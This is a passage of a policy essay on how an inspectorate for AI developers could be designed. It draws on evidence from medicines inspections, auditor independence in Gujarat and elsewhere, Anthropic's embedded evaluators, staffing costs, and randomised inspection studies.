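The MHRA doesn't name companies in its annual reports, but it releases individual inspection reports on request. It sent one person six redacted files, including reports on Glenmark and Alnylam (MHRA, *FOI 24/115 Freedom of information request*, 2024). Anyone who wanted to compare companies would have to request the reports and code the findings themselves.

A public register would save them the trouble. It could be short, with one line for each critical or major finding. Minor findings are best left out, partly because OSHA's press releases concerned only the top 1% of penalties, and a long list of trivial lapses might hide the serious ones. These are Alder's entries after the follow-up:

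| Process | Cause | Grade | Fix due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of research models | Researchers could start a model without telling the safety team | Critical | December | Fixed, checked in April |
| Reading of alerts | One person could close an alert without evidence | Major | January | Replaced before a check |
| Delivery of alerts | Nobody updated recipients when staff left | Major | January | Returned |

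Each entry would also give the company's name and the inspection date. The inspectorate should publish the number of inspector-days at each company alongside the entries, because a company that gets more visits will usually have more findings.

Much of the detail could stay confidential, since the public doesn't need employees' names, a company's training methods, or instructions for getting around a filter. If even a one-line description would help an attacker, the inspectorate could publish the grade and date at once and withhold the rest until the company has fixed the problem or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. The company could ask for redactions, but the inspectorate would decide.

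Companies will object that one bad entry could count against them for years. The register should therefore show successful fixes as prominently as failures, but it should keep old entries, because without them nobody outside the inspectorate could calculate the recurrence rate.

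## Choosing, paying and staffing the inspectors

Inspections only help if the inspectors notice problems and write them down. An inspector the company can replace has a reason to leave problems out, and one who knows much less than the company's engineers may never notice them. So a good law can fail because of who chooses the inspectors, who pays them, or how few there are.

### Four arrangements

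Most medicines inspectors are civil servants. A drug company may have to pay the agency for an inspection, but it can't choose the inspector or have one dismissed. The most common weakness of these inspectorates is a shortage of experienced staff. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the FDA to do more to keep its drug inspectors.

Financial auditors are private firms hired and paid by the companies they audit, and so are the AI auditors that Illinois will require from 2028. A company that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year. Fear for its reputation did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's books, after which it collapsed. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, cites that collapse in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as an example of how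 a single fraud can destroy an auditor, and argues that this risk keeps such firms honest.

A state can also assign private auditors to companies, as California's AB 1 would do with embedded evaluators, and pay them from a common fund, so that companies can't shop around for an auditor.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and stations its own inspectors permanently at nuclear plants. Plant owners cover much of the cost through fees to the commission, but they can't send the inspectors away. The commission moves these resident inspectors between plants every few years so they don't grow too close to the staff. Inspectors can still miss serious damage even when they are there every day. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up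 over years while resident inspectors were on site.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can dismiss the inspector | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | Taxpayers, or companies through fees to the agency | The agency | Too few experienced inspectors |
| Auditors hired by the company | The company | The company | Lenient or false reports |
| Auditors assigned by the state | A common fund | The state | Some false reports continue, and a low fee buys poor work |
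| Resident inspectors | Mostly companies, through fees to the agency | The agency | Growing too close to the staff, or missing slow damage |

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on hired and assigned auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a certified auditor, who visits three times a year and measures its chimney emissions and wastewater.

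Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for filing false reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements despite these apparently strict rules.

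Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
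- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest got 40,000 or 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for dust from their boilers, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors' figures also bunched just under the limit, probably because a barely legal figure attracts less attention than a suspiciously clean one.

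| | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False reports therefore fell by about 80%. A change of personnel doesn't explain the drop, because many firms audited both kinds of plant. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at assigned plants than at plants that had hired the firm.

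A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and it was much clearer for waste water than for smoke. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Gujarat's regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

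The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, flat pay from a central pool and repeat measurements, because every plant in the reformed group got all three. There were too few plants to test each change alone, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the changes would work in isolation. Paying auditors from a pool would not stop a plant from picking a lenient one if it could still choose, and an assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements.

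Some weaker evidence suggests that two of the parts, pay for accuracy and the colleges' visits, may each have had an effect of their own. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This was not a randomised comparison, so something else that changed that winter could explain the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants that had hired them if the colleges had recently checked another of their clients.

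The Illinois audits have the same basic flaw as Gujarat's old system, since the developer picks and pays the auditor. AI auditors may well be more honest than Gujarat's, and a large accounting firm has more to lose than a small local laboratory. But term limits for auditors, or the threat of striking off dishonest ones, would be weak remedies, because Gujarat already had both.

Illinois could keep its private auditors and still fix this before the first audits in 2028. The state would draw the auditor from an approved list and charge the developer a flat fee, which has to cover the cost of the work. Gujarat's flat fee was nearly twice what factories had been paying, and a legislature that copied the system but halved the fee could end up with invented findings again. Virginia may get a similar opportunity early in 2027. According to the Transparency Coalition, a state commission there is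 preparing recommendations on licensing AI auditors, which could include rules on who assigns and pays them.

Random assignment needs a pool of eligible firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, but only a handful of organisations could inspect AI developers. If five firms qualify and four already sell services to the developer, only one can be assigned without a conflict of interest.

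Repeating an auditor's work would be easier at an AI developer than at a factory, because a log from May should be the same in September, while a chimney's emissions change by the hour. Suppose an auditor traces 59 alerts at Alder, an invented developer, and wrongly passes five of them. A second team that retraces 12 of the 59 at random has about a 69% chance of picking at least one of those five. At 20 minutes an alert, the second check would take four hours.

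Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to copy, because two careful people can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, whereas the concentration of dust can be measured. An auditor who earned a bonus for matching the second team would have a reason to guess what that team would say. A bonus would be safer for plain facts, such as whether a file exists or what date is on it.

### Habits, fatigue and familiarity

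Inspectors differ in what they find, even when they have no financial reason to overlook problems. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied private auditors who check working conditions at factories that supply big brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all of its members were men. They also reported fewer when the factory, rather than the brand it supplies, paid for the audit. The teams weren't assigned at random, so better factories may have attracted certain kinds of team, but the result on payment agrees with the one from Gujarat.

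Familiarity with an AI developer can make an inspector more efficient but less impartial. An inspector on a third visit to Alder knows which team is responsible for which log, which saves a day of asking, but may also have come to like the people there. An inspectorate could keep one inspector who knows the company on each team and change the others every year.

An inspector's schedule can also affect the results. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) found that food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had already spent inspecting that day, and fewer when a visit might keep them past their usual finishing time. They were stricter right after visiting a place with poor compliance.

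Whoever plans a visit can reduce this problem at no cost. At Alder, the inspectors should trace alerts in the mornings and stop when they get tired. They should not schedule the release decision for late on Friday afternoon, when everyone is in a hurry to leave. If a team has just inspected a very badly run developer, someone from outside the team could check the grades it gives the next developer.

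### Accenture at Anthropic

AI companies have so far chosen their own evaluators. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack models to find their weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

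Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, though it has conceded the critics' main point about money. It said in the announcement that the funding should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither yet exists (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

The two companies also do a lot of other business together. Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore has a practice built around the product it will assess. If it found Claude unsafe, it could lose clients of its own, even if Anthropic accepted the finding.

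On the same day as the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedding evaluators. One of the letter's minimum conditions is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. Accenture plainly fails this condition. Some of the signatories run organisations that compete with Accenture for this work, so they have an interest in a rule that excludes it, but the rule is still sensible. The Forum also asks for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report, which a direct contract with the company doesn't obviously provide.

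In October, Anthropic set out its own test, that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. This test is easier to pass. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, although a consultant whose whole practice is built on Claude might worry more about the loss.

Anthropic replies that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. It also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. That knowledge is a good reason to have Accenture test how Claude behaves in an office, but a much weaker reason to have it judge whether Anthropic kept its own safety promises, which is also part of the embedded evaluators' job according to Anthropic's announcement.

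### METR's rules on money

Khari Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI* (2026) describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. This description fits Accenture better than METR, which has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR also can't take donations from employees of frontier companies, or donations made at their direction. It relies mainly on charitable donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

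METR seems to have tightened these rules. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

One of the incentives she listed remains, because the companies give METR a large amount of free access to their models, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Even a company that has never paid METR could hurt it quite badly by ending this access.

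A harsher critic, SE Gyges, doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

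Gyges wrote a month before METR's team got its new access. Since then, friendship has not stopped METR from publicly criticising Anthropic's risk report. Six people at one company is also more than a medicines inspectorate would send.

The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's funding is independent, somewhat like that of the auditors in Gujarat, but those auditors were assigned to firms, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could decline to invite it again. Independent funding also didn't stop Anthropic from removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

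Part of Anthropic's answer is to use more than one evaluator. Like OpenAI, it also points out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. That's true and would excuse a clumsy first contract, but it's a poor reason for the company to keep the right to choose its assessor once a state is willing to choose one.

### How many inspectors would six developers need?

The estimate below uses the kinds of visit already described for Alder. The number of visits and the amount of office time are guesses. Office time covers preparing, writing the report and arguing over the company's plan to fix problems.

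| Work at one developer in a year | Calculation | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|
| Full routine visit | 3 inspectors × 5 days | 15 |
| Visits triggered by new models and other events | 3 visits × 2 inspectors × 3 days | 18 |
| Unannounced check of live systems | 2 inspectors × 1 day | 2 |
| Checks on earlier findings | 5 checks × 1 inspector × 1 day | 5 |
| Time kept free for for-cause visits | The same again as the planned work | 40 |
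| **Total at the company** | | **80** |
| Office work | 2 days for each day at the company | 160 |
| **Total** | | **240** |

Inspecting six developers would take 6 × 240 = 1,440 inspector-days. An inspector might have 180 days a year left after leave, training and meetings, so the work would require 1,440 ÷ 180 = 8 inspectors.

The result depends heavily on the office time, which could be longer for AI inspectors because they wouldn't have decades of old reports to copy from, as drug inspectors do. If each day at the company needed four days in the office, the total would rise to 2,400 days, or about 14 inspectors. The inspectorate would also need security engineers, machine-learning specialists, a lawyer or two, and people to read incident reports and keep the register. About 20 people in all seems reasonable.

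Keeping staff permanently at each developer would cost more. Two resident inspectors at each of the six developers would require 12 people, plus specialists to support them. Six-person teams like METR's at Anthropic would require 36, though they would do different work. METR spent about 140 working days on one question, how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. That is more than half the time this plan allows for one developer in a year, so an inspectorate of 20 should not promise to answer questions like that.

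An inspectorate of this size would be cheap by the industry's standards. At an assumed $500,000 per person, including offices and travel, 20 people would cost $10 million a year, or about $1.7 million per developer. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) gives figures on a similar scale, saying that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The whole inspectorate would cost at most 2.5% of the $400 million or more that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend on evaluation each year.

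### Pay, and the job at the company next door

Even with enough funding, salary rules might make it hard to hire inspectors. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting, especially because of the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. A government department paying ordinary civil-service salaries would find recruiting even harder. Lawmakers could exempt the inspectorate from the normal pay scale, as the United States does for some of its financial regulators, and recover the cost from developers through a fixed levy. The levy should not depend on how many findings a company gets, because that would give the inspectorate a reason to find more.

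A small team is also vulnerable to departures. If two of eight inspectors leave to work for a developer at around the same time, the team loses a quarter of its capacity, and their replacements may need a year before they can lead a visit.

Banning people from moving between companies and the inspectorate would be a mistake. Somebody who has run a developer's monitoring knows where problems get missed, such as alerts sent to a mailbox nobody checks. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. A former employee should sell any shares in the developers and stay away from inspections of the old employer for a couple of years, but could still inspect the other five companies during that time.

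Moves from the inspectorate to a developer are more worrying. An inspector who hopes to work at Alder next year has a reason to go easy on Alder now, and this is as true of civil servants as of hired auditors. Inspectors should have to report any approach from a developer about a job at once and stop working on that company's inspections.

Inspectors will also have seen inside all six developers, so one developer might want to hire an inspector for what they know about the other five. The inspectorate could require a year's gap before an inspector joins a developer, and pay the inspector's salary during it. By then, much of what the inspector remembered would be out of date, because AI changes quickly. Two departures a year at $300,000 each would add $600,000 to the budget.

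## Whether medicines inspections improve compliance

An inspectorate that costs $10 million a year is cheap only if it leads companies to handle safety better. Medicines regulators have inspected pharmacovigilance for more than 20 years, but their records contain little evidence about whether inspections have this effect. Inspections could help in three ways, and regulators mostly count only one of them.

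Inspections might lead to fewer recorded findings, better handling of safety reports when no inspector is present, or less harm to patients. These outcomes don't always change together. A company can reduce its findings by tidying its files, which doesn't make patients safer, and a better-trained inspector can record more findings at a company whose work is improving.

### The MHRA's yearly figures

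Most of the figures below come from the MHRA's annual reports. The number of major findings in 2014–15 comes from a trade notice, *MHRA Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report Published*. The last row comes from *A Deeper Dive into the MHRA Good Pharmacovigilance Practice (GPvP) Inspection Metrics* (Ahmad, 2024), a consultant's account of what the agency presented at a symposium.

| Year | Inspections | For-cause | Critical findings | Major findings | Critical per inspection | Major per inspection |
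|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 56 | 14 | 19 | 192 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| 2014–15 | 48 | about 13 | 27 | 169 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| 2015–16 | 35 | 20 | 11 | 94 | 0.31 | 2.7 |
| 2016–17 | 37 | 9 | 6 | 150 | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| 2017–18 | 22 | 6 | 4 | 89 | 0.18 | 4.0 |
| 2018–19 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 78 | 0.22 | 4.3 |
| 2019–20 | 22 | 6 | 5 | 76 | 0.23 | 3.5 |
| 2020–21 | 37 | 21 | 5 | 59 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 2021–22 | 32 | 14 | 6 | 72 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
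| 2022–23 | 17 | – | 4 | – | 0.24 | – |

Critical findings per inspection fell by about 70% between 2014–15 and 2016–17 and have changed little since. Major findings per inspection rose over the same two years and stayed high until the end of the decade. These figures could therefore be used to argue either for or against the view that inspections work.

Pink Sheet's *UK Pharmacovigilance Inspectors Report Drop In Critical Findings* described the fall in critical findings as the third in a row. It quoted an MHRA manager as saying that about one in seven inspections in 2017–18 led to a critical finding, compared with one in six the year before and one in three in 2015–16. But the one in three comes from dividing findings by inspections, and some companies received several critical findings at one inspection. According to the MHRA's report, only six of the 35 inspections in 2015–16 led to any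 critical findings, which is about one in six, as in 2016–17.

The share of inspections with a critical finding was 29% in 2013–14. It was between 14% and 23% in every year from 2015–16 to 2021–22, with no clear trend.

The MHRA's running total of critical findings is also inconsistent. Its 2021–22 report gives 94 since April 2012, but the previous year's report had already given 99, and the annual figures add up to 105.

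### Why the series can't show improvement

The kinds of company inspectors visited varied from year to year. More than half of the inspections in 2015–16 were for-cause, compared with about a quarter in 2016–17. Critical findings fell in 2016–17, and the MHRA suggested three possible explanations: companies had fixed their earlier problems, compliance had improved generally, or the programme had consisted mainly of routine visits. The numbers fit all three. However, two of the six critical findings that year were for failures to look properly for new side effects, and inspectors had already found these failures at earlier visits.

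The mix of companies inspected changed in other ways. In 2017–18, two of the MHRA's 22 visits were to companies it had never inspected before, compared with nine of 18 the year after. In 2020–21 it inspected 23 companies that mainly develop new medicines and 13 that make generic copies, but in 2021–22 it inspected 13 developers of new medicines and 18 generics companies.

Europe had also strengthened its pharmacovigilance law, and the MHRA reported that quality management findings per inspection rose by 66% in 2013–14. Because the law now required more, a company could have received more findings without changing how it worked.

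Inspections changed from 2020 because the MHRA had narrowed their scope, as the section on choosing targets explains, and the pandemic moved them online. Four inspections in 2020–21 produced no findings, and the MHRA says each focused on a single technical area. More than half of that year's inspections were for-cause, yet the year had the lowest rate of critical findings in the table. The choice of targets probably raised the rate while the narrower scope lowered it, and nobody can separate the two effects using the published totals.

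The work that inspectors check also keeps changing. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance unravelled* (2024) reports that 27% of the delegates who answered a poll at the 2024 symposium said their organisations already used AI or machine learning for pharmacovigilance. The inspectors had not yet inspected such a system. When they do, the number of findings may rise simply because they are looking at something new.

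### Return visits after a critical finding

Return visits look like a better test, because inspectors go back to a company they have already criticised. The table combines the MHRA's published findings from these visits for two recent years and compares them with findings from routine re-inspections, which are scheduled visits to companies already inspected.

| 2020–22 | Return visits after a critical finding | Routine re-inspections |
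|---|---|---|
| Number of visits | 10 | 23 |
| Critical findings per visit | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Major findings per visit | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor findings per visit | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| All findings per visit | 3.0 | 5.9 |

Companies with a recent critical finding received about half as many findings as the others. This difference alone does not show that the critical finding led them to improve their compliance.

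Another explanation is that inspectors checked less, because the MHRA uses these visits mainly to review the agreed fixes. An inspector who spends two days on out-of-date leaflets won't find many problems with the literature searches. Ahmad reports the same pattern for 2022–23 and thinks the limited scope is the likely reason.

The rate of critical findings also depends on how the MHRA classifies its visits. In 2020–21 it visited one company partly because of earlier critical findings and partly because the agency's factory inspectors had passed on a concern. The visit produced another critical finding about product information, but the agency classified the visit as based on intelligence. Moving it into the first column would raise the critical findings in that column from two in 10 visits to three in 11.

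Future figures may be even harder to compare, because the MHRA's remote follow-up could replace some of these return visits. Ahmad says the remote option suits companies with a significant finding in one main topic, while those with problems in several topics still get a full re-inspection. If the pilot becomes normal practice, the simplest cases will no longer be counted among the return visits, so the results of the remaining visits will look worse.

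The table also makes the wrong comparison for judging whether a company has improved. We would need to compare two inspections of the same company with the same scope, and even that can be badly misleading.

### How luck can look like improvement

Suppose 36 drug companies all run equally good safety systems. Each has many small faults, and inspectors have time to find only a few, so the number they find depends on which files they happen to open. If that number is as random as the roll of a die, each company will get between one and six findings, and on average six companies will get six findings.

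A year later, the inspectorate returns to those six companies, none of which has changed anything. Each company's result is another roll of the die, so on average one of the six gets six findings again and the other five get fewer. The average falls from 6 findings to 3.5, a drop of 42%, and no company can do worse because they all started at the maximum.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens whenever people select cases for a bad result that was partly luck. Real companies differ, so part of a bad result is usually deserved and the false improvement is smaller than in the example. But luck probably matters a fair amount, given how often the food inspectors in Seattle disagreed about the same kitchen.

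In the dice example, the companies would do as well on the second visit as everyone else. The MHRA's critical findings from 2020–22 roughly fit that pattern, with two from ten return visits (20%) and nine from the other 59 inspections (15%). The companies may still have improved. Ten visits are very few, and inspectors may grade a repeated failure more severely. A company that started out much worse than the rest would also have made real progress by becoming average.

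To remove the effect of luck, we would need a comparison group of companies that had equally bad first results but were not told to fix anything. In the example, their average would also fall to 3.5, which would show that the return visits had achieved nothing. But no regulator could responsibly leave critical failures uncorrected for the sake of a study.

Taking a second sample at the first visit would be a good substitute. Once the inspectors had found something serious, a colleague would check a fresh set of records of the same kind before the company had time to correct anything. The inspectorate would then compare the return visit with this second sample. In the example, both would average 3.5, so the false improvement would disappear.

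Another option is to study cases where inspectors disagree. Suppose two inspectors disagree over whether a finding is major or critical, and a third decides. Companies on either side of that decision should be fairly similar, but only those with a critical finding get closer follow-up. If those companies improve more than the others, the follow-up probably helped. The British inspectorate would need many years to collect enough cases, and an inspectorate overseeing six AI developers would need far longer.

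The simplest experiment would be to choose at random which companies get a routine visit this year and which get one next year, and then examine both groups in the same way. The next section describes similar experiments in other industries.

### What happens between FDA inspections

*Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) uses FDA inspection results over time to study drug manufacturing plants around the world. It examines whether staff keep following the routines that maintain product quality, such as written steps for making and checking each batch. Nobody records this every day, so the researchers checked whether plants did worse at inspections the longer they had gone without one. If so, staff had probably been following the routines less closely.

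They found that such decay was widespread and that an inspection halted it. But the Carlson School, the business school where Siemsen worked, describes renewed attention after an inspection, followed by another gradual decline. In the University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand explains that "people inevitably get complacent about following steps".

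Compliance declined considerably more at some plants than at others. Mergers seemed to make the decline worse, perhaps because staff were worried about their jobs and managers were arguing over how to do things. Being bought by another company seemed to help, which Anand thinks is because the buyers were usually healthier companies that brought better quality controls with them.

The researchers measured time since the last inspection on a logarithmic scale, so going from six months to a year without an inspection counts as much as going from two years to four. If this describes plants accurately, most of the decline in compliance happens soon after an inspection, which would favour short, frequent visits over long, rare ones. An *Erratum* (2020) reversed the sign of one estimate, of how the effect of time depends on a plant's previous inspection result.

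There are two reasons to be careful with the study. A longer gap between inspections leaves more months of records to examine, so inspectors might find more faults even if the staff were no less careful than before. The FDA also schedules inspections by risk, and warns that going several years without one is no reason to have less confidence in a plant. If the agency leaves its safest plants the longest, the true decline in compliance could be even larger than the inspection results suggest.

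This is still the best evidence from medicines that inspections change what companies do, and not only what inspectors record. But it comes from factories, and compliance might decline faster or slower in a safety department than on a production line. Anand thought companies could do more of the checking themselves, and did not conclude that the FDA should visit every month. The same argument supports internal audit at AI developers.

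### Who does the inspecting

The number of findings also depends on the inspector. Jeffrey Macher, who has studied FDA inspectors with John Mayo and Jackson Nickerson, compared how often inspectors detected non-compliance before and after training. According to the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing, inspectors were 7% more likely to detect it after completing the FDA's basic drug course. More advanced courses, such as one on sterilisation, increased the likelihood further.

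Because Macher compared inspectors with their own earlier records, the difference can't simply mean that better inspectors took the course. But the inspectors had also gained experience by then, which might explain part of the difference. Inspectors who had done few drug inspections in the previous 12 months found fewer problems when they returned to the work. Macher suggested that they inspect drugs full-time.

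This makes any trend in findings harder to interpret. If a regulator trains its staff well, findings should rise at first even though no company has got worse. If experienced staff leave, findings may fall and the industry will appear to be improving. This could be happening at the FDA, where drug inspectors have generally left faster than the agency has hired them since late 2021, according to GAO.

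Macher also found that plants with the FDA's worst inspection result were 13% more likely to get another inspection. That is sensible, but selecting plants for bad results produces regression to the mean.

### Do bad inspections predict bad products?

If inspectors record what matters, plants with bad inspection results should later have more trouble with their products. George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah examined this in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017) by comparing inspection results with later recalls. They also considered the role of the inspector's experience.

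A link between poor inspection results and later recalls would suggest that inspectors notice real problems, but it would not show that inspections reduce them. Inspections that led companies to fix problems would weaken the link. If an inspector found a contaminated production line and the company fixed it the same week, no recall would follow, and the poor result would look like a false alarm.

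Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company can recall a batch before anyone takes it, and a company that monitors its products closely may recall more batches than a careless one.

A serious inspection finding need not mean that patients were harmed. In 2024, ten inspections of medicine factories led European authorities to declare the site non-compliant, which stops it from selling medicines in the EU. Only one declaration concerned a medicine authorised for the whole EU, and it did not require a recall, according to the EMA's *Key figures in 2024*. The number of declarations rose to 17 in 2025, but the EMA's figures can't show whether factories got worse or inspectors visited worse ones.

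The FDA's totals have the same weakness. Its drug quality inspections rose from 522 in the 2022 financial year to 972 in 2024, when a record 62% were abroad, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* reports that 92% of inspected firms in the United States avoided the worst result, compared with 87% in India. If the agency went from inspecting these two countries equally to making three inspections in India for every one in the United States, the combined share would fall from 89.5% to about 88% even if no plant changed.

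Inspections can also harm patients. A plant that stops production to make repairs may leave hospitals short of a drug. *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* (2025) examines the link between inspection outcomes and shortages. A full account of how inspections affect patients would include those who missed a treatment as well as those who avoided a bad one.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
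|---|---|---|
| MHRA yearly figures | Findings | Whether companies or inspections changed |
| MHRA return visits | Findings, usually within a narrow scope | How much of the difference is scope or luck |
| Anand and colleagues | How well plants follow routines, judged from inspection results | Whether safety departments slip in the same way |
| Macher's work on inspectors | How training and practice affect detection | Whether companies improve after the problem is found |
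| Ball, Siemsen and Shah | Inspection results against later recalls | Whether the inspection prevented any recalls |

None of these studies directly measures whether inspections reduce harm to patients, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of drug companies with and without pharmacovigilance inspections.

### Two cases where an inspection changed something

Individual cases can't show the average effect of inspections, but they can sometimes show cause and effect more clearly than aggregate data. In 2014 and 2015, a drug company agreed to provide safety materials for several of its products, including a checklist for doctors and information for patients. Years later, the materials were still not available anywhere. The company published some of them only after the MHRA wrote in 2020 to announce an inspection.

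It's hard to think of another explanation for the timing, since the process improved before an inspector had opened a file. The yearly figures omit this benefit and count the case as one more critical finding.

The other case is more directly about patients. Some companies criticised in 2014–15 had to update their product information once they searched properly for side effects (see the section on grading). The MHRA called this a measurable impact of the earlier failures. Doctors and patients received information they would otherwise have received later or not at all, although nobody counted how many people avoided harm as a result.

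### Why harm is hard to measure

The number of people that inspections protect from illness would be difficult to find even if the inspections worked very well. Suppose 20,000 people take a drug each year and one in 5,000 suffers liver damage, causing four cases a year. Doctors could prevent half of these cases if the leaflet included a warning that is now missing. An inspector who gets the warning added a year early would prevent two cases of serious illness.

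But if the average is four cases a year, chance alone will often produce anything from one to eight. A fall from four to two in one company's figures would be indistinguishable from chance. Researchers would need to combine data from many drugs and companies, and to know which warnings had been late. The lack of a study showing fewer injuries is therefore weak evidence that inspections fail, because the usual data would be very unlikely to show a reduction even if inspections had caused one.

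Better use of existing records would help with the other two outcomes. A researcher could request two MHRA inspection reports on each company, keep only the topics covered in both, and have someone grade the findings without knowing which visit came first. This would address the change in scope and inspectors' expectation of progress. To address regression to the mean, the researcher would also need to include companies whose first visit had gone well.

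An AI inspectorate could avoid some of these problems by starting with a few checks that it repeats in the same way at every visit, whatever else it inspects. One good check would be to trace 59 randomly chosen alerts. If the share of mishandled alerts falls between visits, a change in what the inspectors examined can't be the reason.

Even then, repeating the check once would give only weak evidence of improvement. Suppose inspectors sample 59 alerts each year and find four mishandled in the first year and one in the second. If the developer hadn't improved, each of the five would have been about equally likely to occur in either year, like five tosses of a coin. The chance of at most one occurring in the second year is 6 in 32, or about 19%. The inspectors would need larger samples, or several years of the same check, before they could tell the developer that its fix had worked.

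## What experiments in other industries show about inspections

Some regulators outside medicine have chosen at random which firms to inspect. Researchers can then compare inspected firms with similar uninspected ones, so they don't mistake regression to the mean for an effect of the inspections. The results are mixed. For example, random inspections made dangerous workplaces in California safer but hardly changed compliance at polluting plants in India.

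### What a single visit does

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones. Relative to the uninspected firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of effects compatible with the data, were 2.1% to 17.7% for injuries and 8% to 51% for their cost.

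In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. The team found no sign that inspections hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others. The interval for the effect on sales ran from 8.4% lower to 8.8% higher, so a moderate loss can't be ruled out.

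The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because the injury logs that firms keep for the safety agency can be unreliable. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and tell the firm to keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if real injuries fall. In the late 1980s the federal agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor logs. Reported injury rates at very large plants then more than doubled.

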